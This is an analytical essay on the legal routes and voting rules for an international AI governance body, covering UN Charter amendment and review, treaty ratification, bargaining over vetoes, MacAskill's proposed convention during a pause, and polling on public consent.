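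Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs for its work, and no state can veto them. The Assembly set up the Human Rights Council this way in 2006 by 170 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. A subsidiary body can use a different voting rule from the Assembly's, so the Assembly could create a parliamentary body with more seats for larger countries, or a council with seats reserved for the leading AI states. It could not give either of them power over governments, because it has no such power itself.

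Only a Charter amendment could change the Assembly's voting weights or let it give orders to states. Under Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, two-thirds of all members must vote to adopt an amendment, and two-thirds must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Adoption therefore requires 129 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The 117 votes that appointed the Scientific Panel would not have been enough.

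Square-root weighting would increase the voting weight of 69 members, so at least 60 of the 124 losers would have to vote for it too. Proportional weighting has only 36 winners and would need the support of 93 losers. Once in force, an amendment binds every member, including those that opposed it. (The Charter has no exit clause, but the conference that drafted it accepted that a state might leave over an amendment it could not live with.)

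A new treaty can use any voting rule its founders choose, but it binds only the states that join. Its drafters must also decide which states, or how many, have to ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several never have. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any 50 states and took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China would let either country keep it from taking effect, while one that required only a set number of ratifications might take effect without either.

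| Route | Who can block it | Whom it binds | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly resolution | Half of the states voting, or more than a third on important questions | Only the UN itself | One state, one vote, for recommendations |
| Subsidiary body | The same | Only the UN itself | Expert panels, parliamentary assemblies and weighted councils, for advice |
| Charter amendment | Any permanent member; any 65 states | Every UN member | Any scheme |
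| New treaty | Nobody, unless it names states that must ratify | States that join | Any scheme its members accept |

A designer can combine these. The Assembly could create a parliamentary assembly under Article 22, for example, and willing states could promise by treaty to obey its votes on a few narrow questions.

### The Charter review that never met

Campaigners for a new UN Charter put their hopes in Article 109, which provides for a conference of all members to review the whole document. Calling one requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and the votes of any nine members of the Security Council. Each state has one vote at the conference. The permanent members cannot veto the conference, but any of them can block its recommendations by refusing to ratify them.

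In 1945, Article 109 of the UN Charter was a concession to the many countries that disliked the veto. If no conference to review the Charter had met within ten years, the proposal to hold one would go on the General Assembly's agenda automatically. It did, and in November 1955 the Assembly voted to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed the next month, although the Soviet Union voted no and France abstained. A committee then spent twelve years without settling on a time. Sharei's *Reviving Article 109* reports that after 1967 the committee no longer had a reporting deadline.

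Sharei considers the 1955 decision still legally valid because no later vote withdrew it. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, reads the Security Council's wording as a polite way of recording that members did not agree. Both may be right, but a decision that nobody has carried out in 71 years gives little assurance to states that accept bad terms now in return for a review later.

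A more encouraging precedent for reformers is the General Assembly's 1963 vote to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Of the five permanent members, only China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and the United Kingdom abstained. All five still ratified the change within 20 months, and the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 0. Sharei credits political pressure from the UN's many new members, and concludes that a permanent member's opposition in an Assembly vote need not last.

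This shows that permanent members will sometimes accept a reform they dislike, but not that they will accept every reform. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists every change to the Charter so far, the last of which took effect in 1973. These amendments enlarged two councils and adjusted voting thresholds to fit, but none removed a veto or gave states unequal votes in the Assembly.

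Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* gives the campaign's timetable, in which the Assembly calls a conference in 2027 and the conference begins in 2030. If it finished that year and states ratified as fast as they did in the 1960s, a new Charter would take effect in 2032. Some governments are interested. Romania has called for invoking Article 109, and India has raised Charter review in the Security Council, according to Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*. A related French and Mexican proposal, that permanent members not use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, had 118 supporters by May 2026. That is 11 fewer than a conference needs, and France is the only permanent member to have committed to it.

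Reopening the Charter could also make it worse. Heba Aly, director of the Article 109 Coalition, answers in CIVICUS Lens' *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026) that attempts in the Assembly to roll back norms on human rights, gender and climate have not won two-thirds majorities. This is reassuring about bad amendments, but the same threshold also makes the present voting rule hard to change. *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) makes the more modest case that a conference could be worth holding even if amendment looks hopeless, because it would put the permanent members under public pressure to respond.

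### Why strong states demand vetoes or extra votes

Suppose five states vote on two proposals, which illustrate Posner and Sykes's tradeoff between quick decisions and protection from being outvoted. Under the first, three states gain 2 each and the other two lose 5 each. A simple majority would pass it, although the group would lose 4 overall. Under the second, four states gain 5 each and the fifth loses 1. If the vote had to be unanimous, the fifth state would block the proposal unless the other four compensated it, although the group would gain 19 overall. The fifth state could also demand much more than 1 for its consent.

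The better a state can do alone, the less it will risk being outvoted. For example, a leading AI state might value acting alone at 60, membership in a body whose decisions it likes at 100, and membership in one that outvotes it at 20. It should join only if its chance of losing is no more than one in two. If its lead grows and acting alone becomes worth 90, it should accept no more than a one in eight chance. A state with no AI industry, which would get only 10 by staying out, gains from joining even if it loses every vote. The strong state can therefore insist on a veto or extra votes, and the weak state has little leverage to oppose this.

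A strong state's leaders could also change their minds if they came to believe that racing alone would probably end in disaster. Acting alone might then be worth less than 20 to them, and they should join on almost any terms. Persuading Washington and Beijing that the danger is real may do more to get a fair voting rule accepted than any choice of formula.

Forethought's survey of voting structures describes two cases from trade that fit this account. Western governments accepted equal votes in the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) because it was mainly a place to negotiate and they could easily leave. When some GATT members later resisted new obligations, the largest traders withdrew and founded the World Trade Organization under a new treaty. The other members had to join or lose their trading rights with those traders. States that control the best models and chips could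 force an AI treaty on everyone else in the same way, though Christiano would be unlikely to consider that a fair negotiation.

Posner and Sykes also expect groups of similar states, and governments that care more about the future, to accept lower voting thresholds. A patient government can accept losing a vote today because it expects to win others later. This reasoning works for tariffs, which come up repeatedly, but not for a single decision about the lasting values of a very powerful system, since no later victory would make up for losing it.

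The United States would probably not accept a body that could halt American projects unless it had a veto or something close to one. It has already objected to a panel that has no power to halt anything. China would have less reason than the United States to fear votes weighted by population, which would give it 17 per cent, but it would hardly accept an American veto without having one itself. Weighting votes by computing power would suit the United States but not China. The obvious compromise is to give both countries a veto, and everybody else would then be governed by whatever the two could agree on.

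### What small states could ask for

Founders who keep most of the votes for themselves still want weaker states to join, because rules with few members work less well and look less legitimate. They usually offer protection in the founding treaty, according to Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*. A right to leave is one such protection, and it is most common where members have the least power to block decisions:

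| Voting rule in the founding treaty | Treaties with an exit clause |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | 41% |
| Majority, with equal votes | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 77% |

When governments designed the International Monetary Fund, an adviser to the US State Department argued that small countries' right to leave "acts as a brake" on the large ones. Daßler and colleagues add that exit clauses have not made withdrawals more likely.

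An exit clause would protect small states less well in an AI agreement than in the Fund. The Fund needed them to keep the world's currencies stable, but an agreement among the owners of large data centres could work without Tuvalu, and leaving would not protect Tuvaluans from a dangerous system. The United States or China, however, could wreck a pause by leaving. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons lets members leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Daßler and colleagues suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave, and an AI treaty would badly need such penalties.

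Small states would do better to ask for things that stay valuable even when they lose a vote, such as guaranteed access to AI services, money for their own experts, and a separate count of states on amendments. Their bargaining power is greatest before the founders sign, particularly if the leading states want the Assembly's approval, because the 65 smallest members can block any Charter amendment.

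Acceptance may depend on how a body treats its members as well as on how it allocates representation among them. Forethought cites a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations. Delegates considered organisations more legitimate if members really deliberated and outsiders had access, but thought those that decided by consensus were worse at solving problems. The delegates were rating their own organisations, so the survey shows what diplomats prefer, and their publics may have different preferences.

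### A convention during a one-month pause

Few governments will accept new limits on their power while the reason for them still seems remote. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes agreeing in advance on when talks must begin. He thinks AI may speed up technological progress as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, but over months or years, and calls this the intelligence explosion.

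Tests of AI ability, investment figures and economic indicators would help to mark its start, and a panel of leading experts would decide whether it had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month from that point and to host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights or commit similarly aggressive acts. The delegates would draft treaties on matters such as limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy when machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital beings.

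The best feature of the plan is its timing. A declared threshold would give politicians a particular day to act, which they wouldn't have if change were gradual. Delegates would also know more than they do now and could use better AI. MacAskill thinks the United States could accept a month's pause because it would probably be more than a month ahead, and because a pause would give rivals less reason to steal its models or attack. He concedes that the plan suits only a moderately fast acceleration. The convention would open too late if progress took days, and ordinary politics could manage if it took decades. The experts could also declare the threshold too early, or wait for a sudden acceleration that never came while slower dangers built up.

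The seating is much less attractive. Most countries have no frontier developers, so they could meet the pause condition by doing nothing, and perhaps 190 delegations would qualify. But MacAskill regards the United States, China and some European countries as the ones that matter. Foreign delegates would provide "input", and the United States would probably still make the final decisions. He is open to giving other countries more power but doubts that this is feasible. He compares the plan to the founding of the UN, whose Charter he says was drafted almost entirely by Americans.

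The proposal has no voting rule for the delegates, and a month is too short to devise one. Ten-minute opening speeches from 193 delegations would alone take about 32 hours. In 2025, governments needed about eight months to agree on how an advisory panel and a discussion forum would work. Rushed negotiations also give the losing side a grievance. Bellion-Jourdan recounts that when Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future in 2024, its delegate complained that negotiators had never gone through the text together paragraph by paragraph.

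MacAskill expects governments to do most of the drafting before the pause, as founders of new countries often do before a constitutional convention. They would also have to settle the seats and votes in advance, and there is good reason to do so soon, while nobody knows exactly who will be ahead when the threshold arrives. They also need to agree early on who appoints the experts who declare the threshold, because whoever appoints them controls when the pause begins.

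A finished treaty would still need ratification after the month was over. Governments could apply it provisionally in the meantime, as they did with GATT for 47 years from 1948.

### Making interim rules end

Forethought's proposed AGI project, which would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, is also supposed to be temporary. Such promises have a mixed record. Intelsat's members replaced their interim rules within ten years, but the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway. The states that accepted the veto in 1945 were promised a conference to review the UN Charter, which has still not been held.

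The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an intermediate case. It required its members to hold a conference after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The conference met in 1995 as required, because the date was fixed and no state could prevent it. The members extended the treaty indefinitely and left the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers intact. A compulsory meeting guarantees a discussion, but states that want change still have to win enough support for it.

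The rule that applies if renegotiation fails matters more than the date set for it. Under the UN Charter, the veto continues unless countries agree to change it, so its holders need only wait. An AI treaty could instead provide that, without a new agreement, the largest member's share of the votes falls by five percentage points a year. The United States would go from 52 to 47 per cent in the first year and lose its majority, so it would have a strong reason to negotiate before then. This is safer than letting the whole treaty lapse, which could end the limits on dangerous projects along with the unfair vote shares.

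No default will help if the leading state can ignore it by the time of the review. Five years after AGI, one government might no longer need anyone else's money, chips or consent. MacAskill argues that, under his proposed convention, the United States might keep its word anyway, or the treaties could include guarantees, such as making further development an international project. The review should probably come before any decision that would let one member ignore the others, regardless of the scheduled date.

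### What people tell pollsters

*Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) gives the most detailed evidence that publics could accept a stronger world body, though governments often claim that theirs never would. It reports a survey experiment in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States.

Researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which each person chose between imaginary versions of the UN that combined different features. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the features included which body decides, how countries appoint delegates, how votes are divided between countries, whether some members have vetoes, what share of votes a decision needs and how binding it is. If people choose versions without vetoes more often than otherwise similar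 versions with them, the difference measures how much the veto puts people off. This method is more informative than asking whether someone likes the UN, because every choice involves giving something up.

People broadly wanted the UN to keep its authority over member states or gain more. They also favoured giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly, which is encouraging for a parliamentary assembly. LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states* reports that the most popular option often differed from the UN's current arrangement. But opinions varied with whether a reform would give people's own country more or less influence.

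Designers should worry most about that last finding. The six countries have about 42 per cent of the world's people, but even the smallest has more than 45 million. None is in Africa, and none is among the 97 least populous states, whose people would lose most if states no longer had equal votes.

Ghassim and the political scientist Markus Pauli later surveyed people in 17 countries about a world government. Ghassim reports in *New Oxford/Dublin research* that majorities favoured one that was democratic and dealt only with global issues. The exception was the United States, the country whose consent an AI body would need most. Both conditions also make the proposal easy to support, and people who favour a world government "focused on global issues" may disagree about whether a data centre in their own country is a global issue.

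Polls on AI show a similar gap between support for regulation in general and trust in particular regulators. For a 2025 report, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and international rules had wide support. The Pew Research Center, in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate it. Across these countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Trust in people's own country ranged from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India, and Americans were almost evenly divided about theirs.

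On these figures, a council run by the United States and China would start with little public trust in most countries. A body with broader membership might earn more trust, but Pew asked only about particular governments and the EU, so its results don't show how much people would trust a UN regulator.

### Accepting a lost vote

None of these surveys shows that people would obey a world decision they had opposed. Someone who supports a world vote on AI may simply expect to win it. Political scientists call the willingness to accept a result after losing "losers' consent", and it would be fairly easy to test. A pollster could describe a world vote to halt a large AI project, tell a random half of the respondents that their own government had voted against the halt and lost, and ask everyone whether their country should comply. The difference between the two halves would be much better evidence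 of acceptance than support for a world parliament.

Outvoted governments may resist a decision even in the European Union. In September 2015 its members decided by majority vote to share out 120,000 asylum seekers, with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voting against. Romania then took in several hundred people, the Czech Republic took 12 and Hungary took none. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in the EU's court and lost. In a Hungarian referendum in 2016, more than 98 per cent of the valid votes rejected such quotas, though turnout was too low for the result to count. A new world body that ordered a country to stop its most valuable AI project would lack the court, shared budget and decades of practice in majority voting that supported the EU's decision.
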